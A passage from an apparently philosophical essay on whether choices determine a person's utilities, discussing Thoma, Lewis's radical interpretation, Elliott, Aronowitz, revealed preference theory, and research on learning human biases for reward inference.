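The logical point seems right to me, and economists can't avoid it simply by choosing the consistent preferences closest to a person's actual ones. Three consistent rankings of flats C, D and E each change one preference, so they are equally close. Either way of making the Allais choices consistent also changes only one. We could break the tie by appealing to health or risk neutrality, and Beck appeals to additional reasons of this kind. But as Thoma points out, we would then no longer be measuring only what the person wants.

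The second premise is harder to assess. Thoma hypothesises that there is often no psychological fact about which repair of the Allais choices better reflects someone's attitude to risk, but does not estimate how often. Experimenters could test this by explaining the conflict to people, asking them to revise one choice, and repeating the exercise some weeks later with the arguments in a different order. If people's revisions depended on the order, that would support Thoma's hypothesis. If each person revised the same choice both times, her attitudes would probably favour one repair, although she might just be remembering her earlier answer.

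The argument also doesn't apply to every inconsistency, since Thoma sets aside cases in which a person's preferences misrepresent what she wants. Fiona's bets and the shopper's cornflakes are such cases, because both people would know what to change if they learned about the coin or the second aisle. Purification can work for these people if we identify the mistake correctly.

Even vague desires usually rule out some answers. A large flat with a short commute and a park next door is better than C, D and E on any reasonable way of weighing size, commute and nature. So the argument supports reporting a range of utilities instead of a single number. Thoma calls purification futile only when it aims for a *unique* and consistent measure of what such people want.

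Thoma sees two broad ways to treat people with vague desires, and considers the choice between them partly moral and political. Economists could keep a precise measure and openly fill the gaps with other values, such as health, but they would then be measuring something else. Or they could use a framework such as Bernheim and Rangel's, which can leave options unranked. Such a framework better represents someone who switches between two flats because she has no settled view. But it leaves options unranked whenever choices conflict, whatever the reason. It would not rank Fiona's two bets, for example, unless we excluded the choices she makes after a run of heads. It can also rank options that a person's desires do not. If the person choosing between flats arbitrarily settles on the smaller one and then picks it every time, the framework will rank it above the larger one.

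That last possibility affects even people who obey every axiom. Thoma notes that someone might make her preferences consistent by an arbitrary decision while her desires stay as vague as before. The traveller could decide to treat Bangkok as equal to a 75% chance of Cardiff and stick to this in every later choice, although 70% or 80% would have suited her just as well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would then give Bangkok a utility of exactly 0.75, but her desires would only place it somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8.

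## Charity, simplicity and evidence beyond choice

If the traveller's choices fit several utility functions, we could try to decide between them using other evidence, such as what she says, how she feels in Bangkok or what happens in her brain. But we would need a reason to think that this evidence reveals her utilities. The philosopher David Lewis looked for such a reason by asking what makes it true that a person wants something.

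### Lewis's problem

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about his mind. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what the particles in his body are doing, and how all this would differ in other circumstances. From these facts we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

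Nobody could do this in practice. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and he assumes that nothing else does, so two people who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they want. And if the physical facts leave two answers open, there is no further fact about which one is right.

Lewis's interpreter knows far more than the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, who knows what a person would do in every situation but nothing about what goes on inside her. To get from these facts to Karl's mind, Lewis uses six principles. Two of them matter most for utility:

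- *Rationalisation.* Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the ways he could behave at a given moment, the one he follows should have the highest expected utility, or be tied for the highest.
- *Charity.* We should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires that he ought to have, by our standards, with allowance for his experience and upbringing.

Lewis takes these principles from common sense, and calls decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". He thinks they help to define belief and desire, so a state that didn't more or less conform to them would not be a desire, though Karl can still break them occasionally.

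Rationalisation excludes the perverse traveller, who always takes the city she wants least. It does not exclude someone who wants nothing, because whatever she does is tied for best if every action has a utility of 0. It also does not exclude someone who wants only to act exactly as she does. We need charity to exclude these two.

### A perfectly rational man with two minds

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that behaviour would not determine Karl's desires even if he always maximised expected utility and always revised his beliefs correctly. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, works through the argument with numbers for three possibilities that differ in nothing Karl will ever observe or do. Suppose they concern how much life there is in a distant galaxy. Here are two interpretations of Karl:

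| Life in the galaxy | Ordinary interpretation: credence | Ordinary interpretation: value | Twisted interpretation: credence | Twisted interpretation: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| A little | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| A lot | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On both interpretations, the three credences add up to 0.6. The average value of the three possibilities, weighted by credence, is also the same:

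- Ordinary: (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7
- Twisted: (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 7

The two interpretations are otherwise identical. No experience could rule out one of the three possibilities without ruling out the others, so whatever evidence Karl gets, both interpretations give the same expected utilities and predict the same behaviour. But they differ on whether he would prefer a galaxy full of life or an empty one.

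The argument assumes that Karl's basic values never change. If they changed in a way that depended on his beliefs, the interpretations might predict different behaviour. For example, suppose that being confident that someone loves him gradually made Karl care more about that person. An interpretation that attributed this confidence to him would then predict different behaviour years later from one that didn't. Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough to remove the problem.

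### What the representation theorems add

In Ramsey's and Savage's theorems, a person's preferences determine both her beliefs and her utilities. Elliott argues that this does not conflict with the point above, because the theorems start from preferences, and Lewis's interpreter has no way to get a full set of preferences from the physical facts.

Suppose the traveller ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. Offered all three, she takes Cardiff, which doesn't show how she ranks the other two. Lewis's interpreter also knows what she would do if she had different experiences. But to learn whether she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, the interpreter would need to know what she would do after an experience that taught her only that she will go to one of those two cities. She always learns more than that from a real experience. If a travel agent tells her that Cardiff has sold out,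 she may conclude that Bangkok will be crowded too.

Economists usually ask instead what she would choose if her options were different. Elliott replies that she would choose differently only because she believed her options were different, so her beliefs would have changed. That change hardly matters if one city sells out. But someone going out for the evening has a vast number of options, including singing in the street. If only their 83rd and 84th favourites were left, they would have to rethink how the world works, so their choice between those two may reveal little about what they prefer now.

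Elliott concludes that the theorems can help explain how preferences, beliefs and utilities are related, but not how choices determine any of them. This is a strong objection to the claim that choices could determine *everything* a person believes and wants. It is a weaker objection to methods for measuring a few utilities, because offering someone Bangkok or a gamble on Cardiff does not change that person's view of the world very much. The experimenter still has to make an assumption about the person's mind, which is that he or she understands the offer.

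### Charity about desires

Unlike simplicity, charity can rule out the explanation that the traveller wants a miserable holiday and plans badly. We only have to assume that people usually want roughly what we would want in their place. We can then also reject the idea that Fiona, who bets on tails after a run of heads, has a special taste for winning on tails.

Lewis knew that this makes our own opinions the standard, and replied that we could hardly use opinions we don't hold. His more careful version of charity requires only that Karl's desires and ours could come from roughly the same basic values, given our different beliefs. Even this requirement is only approximate, because upbringing changes what people value. Karl, for example, may or may not have learned to like raw eel. The more such differences we allow, the fewer interpretations we can exclude, but if we allow too few, we will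 misread anyone with unusual tastes.

Charity also doesn't help us choose between many of the rival interpretations that matter for measuring utility. For example, a traveller's choices might be explained by a love of Bangkok or a hatred of suspense, and charity gives no reason to prefer either explanation because both attitudes are reasonable.

Sometimes we can't interpret a person as having reasonable desires and also as choosing rationally. If the woman who pays $500 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $10,000 maximises expected utility, the larger loss must be at least 100 times as bad for her as the smaller one. If we find that unreasonable, we have to say she gives the 1% chance too much weight. Lewis's principles don't specify how to trade one kind of charity against the other. According to Elliott, Lewis thought that stronger limits on what people can believe and want would probably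 narrow down the interpretations enough, but said little about what they were.

### Similarity between people

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that he had been wrong to interpret Karl in isolation, and compared him to a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17, because of what that state normally causes. If a fault in one calculator gives the state unusual effects, we still say that the number is in its register. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that normally makes people seek fame, even if it doesn't make him seek it.

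This gives us a way to tell whether someone is perverse. Suppose that in most people a certain brain state leads them to choose Cardiff, and that our traveller is in this state but keeps choosing Amsterdam. Then there is a good case that she wants to go to Cardiff and that something interferes with her choices. Without other people to compare her with, we would have concluded that she likes Amsterdam.

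Similarity excludes interpretations that treat one person as an unexplained exception. It cannot exclude reversing everyone's desires and decision rules, because people would be just as similar to each other as before. It also requires that the same physical states occur in different people, and that we know which group to compare someone with. Lewis admits that human brains might vary so much that Karl would have to be a group of his own. He also accepts that if it is unclear which group Karl belongs to, and different groups imply different desires, Karl's desires are to that extent indeterminate.

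### What people say and feel

The obvious way to distinguish the two travellers is to ask them. One might say that she loves Bangkok, and the other that Bangkok is all right but she can't bear waiting for the result of a draw. Someone who chose 75% arbitrarily can tell us that 70% or 80% would have suited her just as well, which we could never learn from her perfectly consistent choices.

Lewis has a principle that a person's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. He thought there should be a similar principle for desires, but did not quite see how to state it. The difficulty may be partly that people have many reasons, such as politeness, to misreport what they want. They can also be wrong about themselves, as Tversky's students may have been about their own consistency. And few people could say whether Bangkok's utility for them is 0.7 or 0.75 of the way from Amsterdam's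 to Cardiff's, so their words are more useful for ruling out an interpretation than for measuring a utility precisely.

A sceptic could add that speech is just more behaviour. The perverse traveller might also say the opposite of what she thinks, or use "want" to mean "dread". Lewis's interpreter can't rule this out from her words alone, because he has to work out what they mean at the same time as what she wants.

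Feelings provide a partly independent check. If the traveller is delighted to win Cardiff and disappointed to get Amsterdam, that counts against the perverse interpretation. The timing of her feelings can also separate a dislike of suspense from a love of Bangkok, which her choices combine. If she hates suspense, she should be anxious before the draw and only moderately pleased once she is in Bangkok, whereas if she loves Bangkok, she should enjoy it much more.

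This assumes that people enjoy getting what they want, which is usually true but has many exceptions. A parent may want above all for her children to do well after her death, but she will feel nothing when they do. The strength of a feeling also depends on expectations. Winning Cardiff is more exciting when the chance was 10% than when it was 90%. We therefore can't read utilities directly from how pleased someone looks.

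The sceptic can also reverse the meaning of feelings and say that the traveller's delight is really how she experiences disappointment. But each such move makes the perverse interpretation less of an alternative to the ordinary one. If her "desire" for Amsterdam makes her avoid it, complain about it and feel miserable there, it has everything we associate with an aversion. Calling it a desire then looks like a change of notation, like scoring golf so that lower numbers are better. Additional evidence can therefore help either by showing that an interpretation is false or by showing that it differs from the ordinary one only in wording.

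### Learning the mistakes from data

If we knew what someone wants in a few simple situations, we might be able to learn how she makes decisions, then infer what she wants elsewhere. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried this with simulated people who had biases such as short-sightedness. Instead of assuming a particular bias, they trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this cannot work without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows the rewards in some tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal, each of which excludes the perverse planner.

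The results were mixed. Learning how a person plans could lead to better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was an imperfect planner, and its errors outweighed this gain. Shah and colleagues recommended combining data with what we already know about human biases. Later work supports this recommendation. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that knowing the type of bias, even without its strength, often helped a great deal, and Skalse and Abate have since shown that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

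### Looking inside the brain

Facts about how the brain computes choices could rule out some interpretations that fit all of a person's behaviour. If one part of Karl's brain contains his beliefs and another his basic values, we can ask what he would do if he kept his beliefs but had different values. Combining the ordinary interpretation's credences about the galaxy with the twisted interpretation's values gives an average of 6 instead of 7, while combining the twisted credences with the ordinary values gives 4.5. So the two interpretations imply different contributions from each part of the brain, even though both fit Karl's behaviour.

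Elliott warns that different averages need not lead to different choices. Even a perfect test of this sort would not rule out one kind of rival interpretation. On a third interpretation, Karl's credences in no life, a little and a lot are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and his values are 9, 6 and 3. This swaps the credences and values for the empty galaxy with those for the full one. The average is again 7, and because both are rearranged in the same way, changing only one at a time doesn't reveal the swap. Charity might still exclude this interpretation, if we think it unreasonable to hope for a lifeless galaxy.

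All this assumes that we can recognise a desire in the brain. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, argues that for almost every theory of how people are approximately rational, there is another that fits the same evidence but divides the mind differently. Her example is a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but switches to the Xi'an noodles when she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles. Adding a dish she doesn't want should not change how she ranks the other two, but people often behave like this in experiments.

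In one explanation, which Aronowitz adapts from Howes and colleagues, the diner has stable, consistent utilities but can consult them only through noisy samples. When she notices that the Xi'an noodles are clearly better than another dish, she gets a hint that they are quite good. She does the best she can with limited access to her utilities.

In the other explanation, adapted from Icard, the mathematics is the same but she has no stored utilities. Her preferences *are* her dispositions to produce such samples. Icard compares this to a Galton box, a board of pegs through which balls fall and pile up in the shape of a bell curve. The box produces samples from the curve without storing the curve anywhere.

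The two explanations predict the same choices from every menu. If the diner has stored utilities, she may prefer eggplant and have ordered the wrong dish, but if her preferences are dispositions, her order reflected them, and they depend on the menu.

Aronowitz considers several ways to decide between them:

- *Decision theory* doesn't help, because it describes what an ideal agent chooses and has no view about how the agent works inside.
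- *Preferring the more rational explanation* doesn't help either. The diner with stored utilities has consistent preferences, the one with dispositions always acts on her preferences, and it isn't clear which is more rational. We would also be assuming part of what we wanted to find out, namely how rational people are.
- *Brain data* could count against dispositions, if we found a tidy ranking of dishes stored in neurons. But failing to find one would not refute stored utilities, since nobody expects the brain to store them as a list.
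- *Simplicity and similar virtues* favour stored utilities if people are very consistent and dispositions if they are very erratic. Most people seem to be somewhere in between.

She concludes that we first need criteria for what counts as a preference in an imperfect agent, and suspects that these will be partly normative.

Evidence about mechanisms therefore doesn't fully answer her argument, but it may make the answer less important. Suppose we learned that the diner's samples are noisy but unbiased, so that with enough of them she would settle on eggplant whatever else was on the menu. Then both explanations would give the same ranking, and would differ only on whether it was already hers before she had thought that long. If the sampling were biased, more of it might never produce a stable ranking, and we would have less reason to think there was a single utility function to find. Brain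 experiments could help show which is true.

### Whether there is a fact to find

So far we have assumed that utilities, or at least preferences, exist in a person's mind. Revealed preference theorists deny this. They point to a theorem that a complete and transitive ranking fits all of someone's choices if those choices meet a consistency condition: if she ever chooses x when y is available, she never chooses only y when x is available. On their view, this ranking is all that economists need to mean by her preferences.

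In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman objects that people choose according to what they believe their options are. Romeo poisons himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so if choices define preferences, he preferred death to eloping. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy can't choose whether Elizabeth accepts his proposal, but we can't predict whether he will propose unless we know whether he wants her to accept. Hausman concludes that preferences are mental states that, together with beliefs, cause choices.

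It does not follow that utility is a mental quantity. Hausman treats ordinal utility as only a marker of an option's place in someone's preferences, and denies that it is pleasure or anything else that people try to accumulate. On this view, the preferences are real, but the utility numbers measure nothing in the mind beyond the order of those preferences.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies to critics that arguments about beliefs show only that we need to consider a person's mind when we describe her *options*. Her preferences can still be patterns in her choices between those options. We could then say that eloping was not among the options as Romeo saw them, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranked it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the further objection that a pattern of choices cannot explain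 the choices in it. She argues that an explanation can work by unifying what we observe, without identifying causes.

Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, reports the opposite view, held by Franz Dietrich and Christian List. They argue that we should provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best theories posit, as we do in other sciences, and that our best theories of choice posit preferences and beliefs. Moscati agrees with their criticism of behaviourism but objects that there is no single best theory of choice. Some successful theories use utilities, some add probability weights, and others use rules of thumb with no utilities at all. We would contradict ourselves if we believed in everything they posit. Moscati prefers to use mental terms without claiming that they describe anything in people's heads.

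Moscati's objection is a good reason not to accept any one theory's utilities as real yet. But disagreement among theories doesn't show that there is no such quantity. Scientists, for example, disagreed about what heat was long after they had useful thermometers.

These views differ on what it means for choices to leave utility undetermined. Suppose no choice would distinguish the traveller who loves Bangkok from the one who hates suspense. If utility only summarises choices, the two have the same utilities, and nothing is missing from our description. If utility is a mental quantity, they differ in a way we can't learn from their choices, though their words and feelings might help.

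Lewis's view is between these. There is a fact about what the travellers want if one interpretation fits all the physical facts and principles better than any other. If several interpretations are tied, there is no fact about the points on which those interpretations disagree. He suggests that we could then ascribe to someone only the attitudes that the tied interpretations share. For example, if the best interpretations of a traveller put Bangkok's utility anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, we can say that she prefers it to a 60% chance of Cardiff, but not how it compares with a 75% chance.

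The difference also matters for the traveller who settled on 75% arbitrarily. How she arrived at that number is irrelevant if utility summarises choices, but if utility measures how much she wants to go to Bangkok, the number is more precise than her desire.
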